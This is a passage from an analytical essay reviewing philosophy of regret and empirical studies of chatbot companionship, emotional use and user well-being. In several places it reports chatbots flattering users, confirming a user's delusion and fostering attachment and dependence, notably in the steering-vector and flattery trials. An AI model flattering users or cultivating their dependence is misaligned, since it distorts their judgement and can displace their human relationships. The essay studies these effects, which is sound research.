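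A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had him. Even so, she should wait until she is more ready to be a mother. Harman gives a similar case of parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would enable him to hear. If they decide against it, his deafness will shape his character and friendships, and they will love the person he becomes and not wish him different. Some deaf advocates think leaving such a baby deaf is the right choice, but the parents' future gladness doesn't seem enough to show that it is.

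Harman sets aside cases where the gladness rests on a mistake. If misleading evidence convinces an explorer that she has made an important discovery, she will be glad she went, but nobody would take her gladness as a reason to go. The user who thanks Claude for confirming that he is under surveillance is in much the same position. The teenage mother's case is different because her gladness is reasonable and she understands her situation.

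Harman explains why this reasoning is so tempting with a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no worse placed to know the facts or evaluate them, she should have that preference now. Her later self is treated as an expert, which is also why regret seems more trustworthy than a thumbs-up.

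But the girl would be glad whichever she chose. If she waits and has a child at thirty, she will love that child and not wish she had started at fourteen. As Harman notes, if gladness showed that a choice was right, both choices would be right, which is impossible. The choice between working on the paper and seeing the film is different, at least if seeing the film would have left the person wishing she had worked. In that case, her gladness at having worked favours working over seeing the film.

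The companion user is probably more like the girl. After a year of evenings with the chatbot, he is fond of it and glad he started. If he had spent the year seeing more of his friends, he would very likely be glad of that too. His gladness would be real in either case, but it wouldn't show which year was better for him.

The companion user may also have changed during his year with the chatbot. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now likes her tendency to challenge authority, but she knows the army would make her more respectful of it and that she would come to value the change. She argues that this is not a good reason to join. The same applies to the companion user if the chatbot has made his friends seem dull.

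### Attachment and regret

Wallace (2016), also a philosopher, explains in *Précis of The View from Here* why people in these situations can't regret what they did. He understands full regret as a preference that the past had been otherwise, strong enough that the person would change it if they could. Its opposite is affirmation, a preference that the past not have been otherwise. When we love someone, we affirm their existence, and Wallace thinks this commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it. The young mother can't both wish that her child existed and wish that she had never conceived him.

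But her inability to regret the decision does not justify it after the fact. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, someone can be unable to regret an action and still believe it was unjustified at the time.

Wallace extends this reasoning to history. Most people alive today would not exist without the wars and crimes of past centuries, so he concludes that loving them may commit us to affirming those horrors. The London Review of Books called his book "occasionally outrageous", and many readers will resist this step. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can surely wish there had been no war, even though she is glad to be alive. If so, attachment doesn't rule out regret as strictly as Wallace believes. For a developer reading survey answers, though, the weaker claim that attachment often makes regret unlikely is enough.

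Suppose a chatbot encourages a woman to quit her job with no savings. She spends a frightening year looking for work, moves to another city to find it, and meets her husband there. Five years later, a survey asks whether she regrets taking the advice, and she says no. The advice was still bad, and most people who followed it would not have met a spouse as a result.

Users can also become attached to the chatbot itself. A user who loves a companion persona has a reason to affirm the evening he first opened the app, just as the mother has a reason to affirm her decision. A developer should therefore expect little regret from its most attached users, whether or not the attachment is good for them. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties is meant to protect these same users.

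An attached user's gladness should not be dismissed, because loving something usually counts in favour of a life that contains it, and counts for a great deal on a desire theory of well-being. His gladness is decent evidence that he has something he values, but much weaker evidence that he is better off than he would have been without it. A developer could learn more by asking about particular hardships. A young mother may say that she regrets nothing and also that leaving school early was hard on her, and a survey that asked only about regret would miss the second answer.

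### How much silence is worth

Both regret and its absence can mislead, but reported regret is the stronger evidence. Most people dislike admitting that they were wrong, so when someone does so without being asked, they usually have a reason. The main explanations other than a bad choice are bad luck and a passing mood, and a developer can check for both by asking again later and comparing people who chose differently. There are many more reasons why someone who was harmed might not report regret. They may still believe something false, have grown attached, or have left, and some people only come to regret a choice twenty years later. That is why the invented figures in the earlier probability example moved the estimate so much further when a user reported regret than when he didn't.

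Even a small amount of regret is fair evidence of harm. The roughly 270 conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found regret would be reason enough for Anthropic to have Claude ask what a user wants to say before it writes a break-up message. This would be means paternalism, since the people who wrote "it wasn't me" already wanted to sound like themselves. The 13,000 similar conversations without voiced regret are no reason to think that Claude's help left those users better off.

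The absence of regret is good evidence of benefit only when a person who had been harmed would probably know it and say so. If a man chose a laptop with Claude's help and says six months later that he would buy it again, he knows how well it works and has no reason to hide any disappointment. If a user of an AI companion said he would spend his evenings with it again, the developer would need to know much more about him before treating his answer as evidence of benefit.

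## Surveys and conversation records of emotional use

People regret particular choices, and someone who uses a chatbot for companionship may never make one he considers a mistake. To learn how he is doing, a developer could look at his conversations with the chatbot or ask him how his life is going. Researchers have done both to study affective use, which is the use of chatbots for emotional support, personal advice or companionship. They observed people's existing use without telling anyone to use a chatbot more or less.

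### How much emotional use there is

OpenAI looked for emotional conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the model aloud, because it expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports about 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives a total of nearly 40 million "interactions", which seems to be the number of classifications rounded up. Some descriptions of the study say 4 million, which matches neither the number of conversations nor the number of classifications and may be a mistake for the roughly 4,000 users who answered a survey.

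Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about a conversation. The model first answers five broad questions, about signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, problematic use and dependence on ChatGPT. Where it answers yes, it then answers related questions from a list of twenty. These cover, for example, whether the assistant called the user "honey" or "sweetie", and whether the user looked for comfort or said that ChatGPT was easier to talk to than friends. OpenAI kept only the answers, so its staff did not read the conversations.

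Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study. Heavy users showed more emotional cues of every kind. But most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English showed any given cue in under 1% of their conversations or never. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations, but these people would barely affect an average across ChatGPT.

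OpenAI also followed the heavy users for up to three months. For most of those with at least 14 days of use, emotional cues stayed level or became less common, while a small group showed more of them over time. OpenAI could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in these users' lives, such as a divorce, caused the increase. The decreases are also hard to interpret, because people entered the group on a day of very heavy use, which may have been an unusually bad day, and many would have calmed down anyway.

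*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) found that emotional use of Claude was also rare. Anthropic took about 4.5 million random conversations from two weeks in April 2025, removed requests for writing, such as stories or blog posts, and used Claude to identify the affective conversations. These made up 2.9% of the total, and most were about relationships or personal growth. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so the figures for an app built for companionship would probably be very different.

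The share of conversations that are affective may be much lower than the share of people who rely on Claude for emotional support. If every user opened thirty chats a week about code and one about their marriage, Anthropic would find that only about 3% of conversations were affective, even though every user relied on Claude for emotional support.

The figure also depends on the definition. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that roughly 6% of conversations came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. This definition includes questions about medication, debt and job offers, so the figure doesn't mean that emotional use had doubled in a year. Health and careers alone made up more than half of the guidance conversations.

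### Checking the classifiers

OpenAI compared what its classifiers found with what users said about themselves. In November 2024, it showed users a pop-up survey of 11 questions, and 4,076 people answered. About 400 of them had enough English conversations to analyse. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness or dependence, and more in which they expressed affection or asked for support.

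This is decent evidence that the classifiers can find people who feel close to ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues go further and suggest that emotional cues could be useful signals of users' well-being. But the survey didn't ask how people's lives were going, and the companion user could agree that ChatGPT was his friend whether his life was going well or badly. OpenAI asked whether people enjoyed casual conversations with ChatGPT, would be upset to lose it, and found it more comfortable than talking face to face. The closest question to well-being was whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people.

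The classifiers for problematic use and dependence also share a limit with OpenAI's later estimate of heightened emotional attachment. Both count cases of something that people had already judged worrying.

### Sounding happier

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes how the company tried to measure whether people's mood improved during a conversation. For conversations with at least six messages from the user, a small Claude model rated the first three and the last three on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). On average, people sounded slightly more positive at the end than at the beginning, though the most common result was no change.

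Anthropic told the model to rate only the feeling people expressed and ignore the subject. Its instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive feeling. That may be a sensible way to measure tone, but the message would alarm a friend who received it.

A score can also rise just because of how conversations usually go. Suppose a woman spends three messages describing how her manager humiliated her, which the model rates as negative (−0.5). Claude helps her draft a reply, and her last three messages are neutral questions about the wording (0). Her score rises by half a point, though she may be just as upset as before. People also tend to say thank you at the end, which can raise the score too.

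Anthropic acknowledges that people may simply state their problems first. It does not claim lasting benefit, because it measured words in single conversations and did not follow anyone over time. Even a hedonist would want to know how people felt the next day. Anthropic calls the absence of clear downward spirals reassuring, and to some extent it is, because if Claude often talked people into despair, their last messages would probably show it. But the study left out delusions and extreme use, and its method would probably record an improvement in mood if a user thanked Claude for confirming his delusion that the police were watching him.

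### Asking people directly

For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. By Claude's sorting of their answers, 16% mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. Most of those who mentioned support had experienced it themselves or seen it in others, but fewer than half of those who mentioned dependence had.

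Many people who value emotional support from AI also worry about depending on it. Since 16% mentioned one of these, 12% mentioned the other, and 22% mentioned at least one, about 6% must have mentioned both. If the two were unrelated, only about 2% would have (16% of 12%). A developer that worried about dependence would therefore be applying a standard that many of these people already hold.

Interviews can tell a developer what happened away from the chatbot. One user in South Korea had talked more to Claude when a friendship became strained, then lost the friend, and called this "a stupid choice". A man in Argentina said that AI helped him get through bad nights when his wife was asleep and his psychologist was unavailable. A classifier might find the same signs of distress and comfort in both men's conversations, though one man's use cost him a friend and the other's seems to have filled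 a gap. (The South Korean may be a woman, since Anthropic gives only the country.)

Anthropic notes two weaknesses in its interviews. The participants were active users who had already found Claude valuable, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before asking how those hopes could go wrong. Someone who has just praised AI for its company may then name dependence because it is the obvious drawback. Anthropic replies that the question order would have linked every hope to its matching fear about equally, whereas some links were much stronger than others. This partly answers the concern, but some hopes have more obvious drawbacks than others, so the question order could still have produced uneven links.

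Like Musk's poll of Twitter users, the interviews probably missed most people who had already left, and a huge sample doesn't make up for that. Because Claude was the interviewer, some people may also have been too polite to complain.

OpenAI's survey had a similar problem. It appeared as a pop-up only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones. Users could also ignore the pop-up, so those who answered may have liked ChatGPT more than the average user did or had more free time.

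Differences between voice and text conversations can also reflect who chooses each mode. In a separate sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial that accompanied OpenAI's platform study, they found no clear evidence that voice users were more emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

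### Four weeks with Ash

Ash is a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new Ash users over four weeks. Slingshot employs two of the four researchers and paid the lead researcher a stipend. The fourth lists Slingshot among several sources of pay or funding.

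Users answered one question on each subject at the start and again in the fourth week.

| Question | Scale | Average at start | Average in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0 to 10 | 4.96 | 5.46 |
| Satisfaction with relationships | 1 to 9 | 4.50 | 5.03 |
| Sleep quality | 0 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.02 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 0 to 7 | 4.83 | 5.10 |
| Belief in having special abilities | 1 to 4 | 2.19 | 2.18 |

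The last question was meant to check whether Ash was inflating people's opinions of themselves, and Ash apparently wasn't. Answers to the other four questions improved modestly. They reflect a person's well-being more closely than ratings of a chatbot's replies do, and it is encouraging that people were leaving the house slightly more often.

But the study had no comparison group. People tend to download a mental health app when things are going badly, and things often improve on their own. If a man usually rates his life at 5.5 but drops to 5 after an argument with his brother, he may be back at 5.5 a month later with or without the app, a gain equal to the study's average. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

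The results also include only people who were still responding in week 4. Half of them had used Ash on at least 19 of the 28 days, and the group used it more than typical customers did. Some people probably left because Ash didn't help them, and others because they felt better and no longer needed it.

People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes had slightly better outcomes, after adjusting for where they started. The number of messages they sent did not significantly predict any of the four outcomes that improved. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that developers should encourage people to come back regularly rather than have longer conversations. If they are right, return visits are a better sign of benefit than how much people chat, which would support OpenAI's practice of tracking return visits.

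The evidence for this is weak, though. Ten more days of use was associated with only about 0.27 points more life satisfaction. People who sent more messages also tended to do slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance. The study therefore does not show that the number of messages makes no difference. Total minutes of use, which rise when conversations get longer, did predict better outcomes. People who were recovering for other reasons may also have found it easier to keep up a daily habit.

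### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The headline suggests that the companions may make people lonelier, but a survey that questions people only once can't rule out that people who were already lonely or struggling turned to the companions because they wanted somebody to talk to.

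Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show whether chatbot use precedes loneliness or follows it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

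There is some evidence that loneliness affects chatbot use and some that chatbot use affects loneliness, and the result depends on how researchers measure loneliness. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the first effect intuitive and the possible second effect more surprising. The evidence for the second effect depends on the single-question measure of loneliness, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

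In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots might lower well-being. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Most of those who had used chatbots intensively at first still did. People who used chatbots more at the second survey had lower well-being, even after accounting for their well-being a year earlier, and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns for companionship and for confiding in chatbots, and concluded that chatbots may be displacing human contact.

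The study measured well-being with six questions, on life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. Half are about a person's social life, so people who see their friends more would tend to score higher even if company did not improve their general mood.

The estimated effect through human contact is also tiny. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on time spent with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being. The effect through contact is the product:

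0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being

That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Zhang and colleagues say that reduced contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. But in their estimates for intensity of use, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations remained after accounting for contact, about three times as much as contact explained. This remainder was not statistically significant, but it may not be zero.

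Timing is a more serious difficulty. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen since the first, or whether chatbot use had risen before that. The companion user's friends may have moved away before his long evenings with the chatbot began. In a further check, the researchers simulated what people's use might have been between the surveys. The more weight they gave to use a year earlier, the weaker the link between use and later well-being became. This could happen if low well-being were partly driving recent use, but also if only recent use did harm.

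Zhang and colleagues also lost touch with 63% of the original group, often because people had left the recruitment website. Those who took part again had been less happy at the start, and less intensive users, than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but there may have been others.

A developer could track when people's use changes more accurately than outside researchers can. Character.AI can presumably tell from its records when a user's conversations became longer, while Zhang and colleagues had to rely on what people remembered on two occasions. Anthropic tells people who take its interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and may compare their answers over time. In March 2026, it announced an interview study of whether Claude was making people's lives better "in the ways they want".

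Suppose a study had asked a user of a companion chatbot every month how often he saw his friends. If he had stopped seeing them before he began talking to the chatbot every night, the chatbot could not have started the decline. If the chatbot came first, it might have caused the decline, or he might have lost his job and withdrawn from everyone. Even complete records of his conversations and friendships would not show what he would have done that year without a chatbot. Anthropic found the same gap in its study of personal guidance. In that study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, but the transcripts could not show whom the others would have asked without Claude.

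## Randomised trials of chatbots and well-being

We can't observe how the companion user's year would have gone without the chatbot, but a large randomised trial is nearly as good. Researchers randomly assign a few thousand people to spend a month with or without a chatbot. The two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of people who have just lost a job, whose friends have moved away or who are naturally cheerful, and they will also be alike in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the chatbot group is lonelier at the end by more than chance would explain, the chatbot very probably caused the difference.

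A randomised trial can show the effects only of what was assigned at random. If people in the chatbot group choose how long to talk, comparing those who talk more with those who talk less is no better than a survey at showing whether longer use affects well-being. If both groups get a chatbot, one warm and one formal, the trial can show which version is better for people but not whether either is better than no chatbot. Several of the largest trials so far have this second limitation.

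### How the trials score well-being

Researchers mostly measure well-being with short questionnaires. The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, has five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". People rate each from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), and researchers multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100. The short UCLA loneliness scale has eight statements, such as "I lack companionship", which people rate from "never" to "often". Choosing a scale involves a view about what matters in a life, but researchers can use either scale to test whether two groups differ in what it measures.

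Most of the effects below are fractions of a standard deviation. Standard deviations on the WHO-5 are commonly about 20 points, so an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would be about one point. Moving one answer up one step adds four points, so the average would rise by one point if one person in four moved one answer up one step and nobody else changed.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT over 28 days. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran it alongside OpenAI's analysis of its own traffic. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The team registered its plans in advance and wanted to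 learn which features of ChatGPT affect people (MIT Media Lab, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*).

The researchers measured four outcomes:

- loneliness
- time spent with other people
- emotional dependence on the chatbot
- problematic use, such as use that is compulsive or gets in the way of the rest of life

The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, although both people and the chatbot talked differently across conditions. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported some effects of the conditions, including an apparent early advantage for voice, but they reported none in the revised version.

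In every group, people who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse. Random assignment doesn't show that heavier use caused this, because participants weren't assigned an amount of time to talk. Suppose a hard month leads half the participants to talk to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day and leaves them with a loneliness score of 22 out of 32, while the others talk for 5 minutes a day and end with 16. The heavy users would be six points lonelier even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove the gap if the hard month began in week two.

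The chatbot could still be part of the cause. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning how long participants talk to it each day, for example 5 minutes for half of them and 40 for the other half.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out another limit, which is that everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT. Loneliness may have risen or fallen over those four weeks for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, such as the time of year. The trial is most useful for the narrower decision of whether to use the neutral or the engaging voice. That choice made no detectable difference to these four outcomes over a month.

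### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied one feature much more precisely to test what happens when a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its user by joking, showing emotion, talking about its own supposed life and taking a personal interest in the user.

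The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to download and modify. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces a word. The researchers trained one extra list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that each paired a companion-like reply with a formal one. When they added this list partway through the calculation, the model's replies became warmer and expressed more interest in a relationship. When they subtracted it, the replies became cold and businesslike. They could also add or subtract half as much, which gave them five settings, including the unmodified model.

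Users can override an instruction such as "be friendly", though writing one would have been simpler than steering the model. In simulated conversations, a request to change style moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

The study involved 3,534 British adults, of whom 2,028 signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a setting, a topic (their emotional lives or British policy debates), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The other 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later.

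People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones, but they did rate them more engaging, by 11 points on a 100-point scale after the first conversation and by 4 points by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because people grew a little tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more, by about the same amount.

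A developer that collected ratings only from first conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. But a developer that waited a month would also have chosen the warm version, because participants still rated it higher.

The other results give less reason to pick the relationship-seeking version. These warmer versions left people in a better mood right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the WHO-5, the UCLA scale and questionnaires on depression, anxiety and social contact into two scores, for emotional and social health. After four weeks, emotional health did not differ between the warm and cool versions, with an uncertainty of only about 0.05 standard deviations either way. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations better with the warm versions, a difference small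 enough to be due to chance.

People also became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. Each week, they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with those versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the sadness someone might feel at the end of an evening class. Still, people who had the relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

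Of the five settings, the half dose produced the most attachment. People liked the model less at the full dose, the warmest setting, perhaps because it was too friendly. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. On a scale where 1 is the full dose, the typical 2025 model scored about 0.3, which is closer to the half dose than to the full dose.

Some of what people enjoyed at first may have been flattery, because the dial may have changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. On automated tests, sycophancy rose steadily as the researchers turned the dial up, from 37% at a setting below the range they used with participants to 89% at one above it.

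After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people also shifted 14 points towards seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool, and were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. A single conversation did not significantly change that belief. The change in belief matters when relying on users' later approval, because someone who thinks the chatbot has feelings is judging their time with it partly on a belief that the chatbot encouraged.

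### Comparisons that chance did not make

Some of the study's most quotable findings compare people who had a month of daily conversations with people who had a single conversation. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to them, so the groups may have differed from the start. For example, people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be more sociable than people who sign up for just one conversation.

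At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. In the month-long group, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the model once. This fits with growing attachment but doesn't prove that the extra conversations caused it.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the conversation topics. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had one conversation, however, the emotional group looked no worse and the policy group looked better. Daily discussions of housing or taxes may have been good for people. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations did not directly harm people but took the place of something better. This interpretation depends on the comparison with the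 one-conversation group, which was not randomised.

### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel pulled to the slot machine every evening and no longer enjoy it.

This distinction is useful because it depends so little on a theory of the good life. If the companion user enjoyed his evenings less each month and was more upset whenever he missed one, we could worry about him without claiming that friends are worth more than software. A hedonist would worry, and the user probably would too if he saw the figures.

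Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in each participant. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was as a measure of liking, and sadness at the end of the week's conversations as a measure of wanting. They then estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
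| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. This group includes anyone whose wanting rose and whose liking fell, however slightly. In the table as a whole, 68% of people wanted the model more over time and 41% liked it less. If wanting and liking had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have done both (68% of 41%), which is more than the 23% who did. So for most people, wanting and liking moved together, as they usually do.

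The randomised comparison is more informative. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person would show the pattern. They calculated this from the difference in risk:

Number exposed per extra case = 1 / (risk with warm version − risk with cool version)

A figure of one in 23 means a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, or roughly 25% of people versus 21%. The figure was one in 11 when comparing people who discussed their emotions with a warm version to people who discussed policy with a cool one.

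The evidence for the first estimate is moderate. The researchers tested only for an increase, and if warmth made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about one time in 40. Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate the "number needed to harm", but the study did not show that the extra person was worse off. Sadness at saying goodbye is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement fades and attachment deepens in many good marriages too, but they think chatbots differ because people also felt less understood by the model over the weeks.

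Developers could look for the same pattern in records they already have. A user whose visits become more frequent over six months while his ratings decline may want the product more and like it less. Developers would need both records to see this, and they would still have to check with him, since he might be visiting more because his job now requires it.

### Taking a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies.

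Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

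Talking about a problem left people feeling slightly worse than talking about a hobby, by 0.09 on the researchers' combined well-being score. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

Within the trial, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. This is weak evidence that the advice helped, because the trial didn't assign people to follow it, and those who did may have been more ready to change their lives anyway. The hobby group showed the same pattern, and people in it who followed suggestions gained at least as much as those who followed personal advice.

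Luettgau and colleagues had no control group that went without a conversation, so they can conclude that advice was no better than a chat about hobbies, but not that it was useless. Three weeks is also a short time for advice to improve well-being. If ChatGPT persuades a man to retrain as an electrician, his well-being may dip for a year before it rises.

When researchers gave the chatbot background information about the person, people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and scored slightly higher on well-being at the follow-up (by 0.05). They were still no better off than the people who had talked about hobbies.

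### Flattery over three weeks

A single conversation with a flattering chatbot can make people surer that they were right, but a trial that short can't show what happens to their friendships. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. Some talked with a flattering chatbot about personal matters every other day for three weeks, others did the same with a neutral or challenging one, and a control group had no chatbot.

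People who had the flattering chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful and felt better after them than people who had the neutral one. They also ended up less satisfied with their interactions with real people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people as before, and did not feel significantly less understood by them. Both groups felt more understood by other people than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points with the flattering chatbot, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one.

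The effect is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. But it is randomised evidence that time with an endlessly agreeable partner can lower a person's opinion of his friends even when the friends behave no differently, which was only a possibility in the companion user's case. A company that surveyed users only about the chatbot would record an improvement.

### Chatbots compared with something else

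Trials that include people without a chatbot give better evidence of whether using one is worthwhile. The Longitudinal Randomized Control Study mentioned above assigned 183 people to talk to an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that AI companions are uniquely addictive, though few people in a general sample would be as drawn to one as those who seek it out.

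*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied students in their first term at university. Every day for two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be supportive, and others wrote one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that there were 296 students and that only those who texted another student became less lonely. Texting Sam did no better than writing in the journal.

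A developer could reasonably reply that a fellow student is an unusually good alternative to a chatbot, because new students are looking for friends and the two might meet in person. Someone awake with a sick child at three in the morning doesn't have that option. For her, the journal is the fairer comparison, and the chatbot did no better or worse than the journal.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness over a week. The strongest evidence of a benefit that outlasts the conversations comes from a chatbot built as treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either four weeks with a therapy chatbot called Therabot or a place on a waiting list. Symptoms fell further in the Therabot group, and the advantage remained four weeks after the main treatment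 period. A waiting list is a weak comparison, since people on it know that they have yet to receive help. The participants also had a specific problem, and the chatbot used methods that therapists had already tested on it, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of open-ended chat with a companion persona.

In the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks, they became slightly less lonely. At the follow-up two weeks later, Zhao and colleagues found that the people who had gone longer without AI felt more competent and more in charge of their own lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant when the ban ended. People may have rediscovered that they could do tasks such as writing emails without AI.

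Participants may instead have been proud of sticking to the ban. They also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and those in the two-week group may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The researchers made the control group abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem. In the two-week group, 42% said their social lives had improved, and about the same share said little or nothing had changed.

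### What short trials and averages miss

Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, which the companion user, at two hours a night, reaches in less than two evenings. If harm or benefit takes a year of such use to appear, none of these trials could have detected it.

Payment also makes the trials unlike ordinary life. In the relationship-seeking trial, people earned £12 an hour to talk to a model they had not chosen, on a fixed schedule. Ordinary users can delete a companion app that bores them or talk late into the night with one they love. The trials mostly show how moderate, scheduled use affects people in general, not how heavy use affects those who want it.

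Both the advice trial and the MIT and OpenAI trial also used an old model, GPT-4o (the May 2024 version in the advice trial). Newer models may be less sycophantic, have better memory and give better advice, any of which could change the results.

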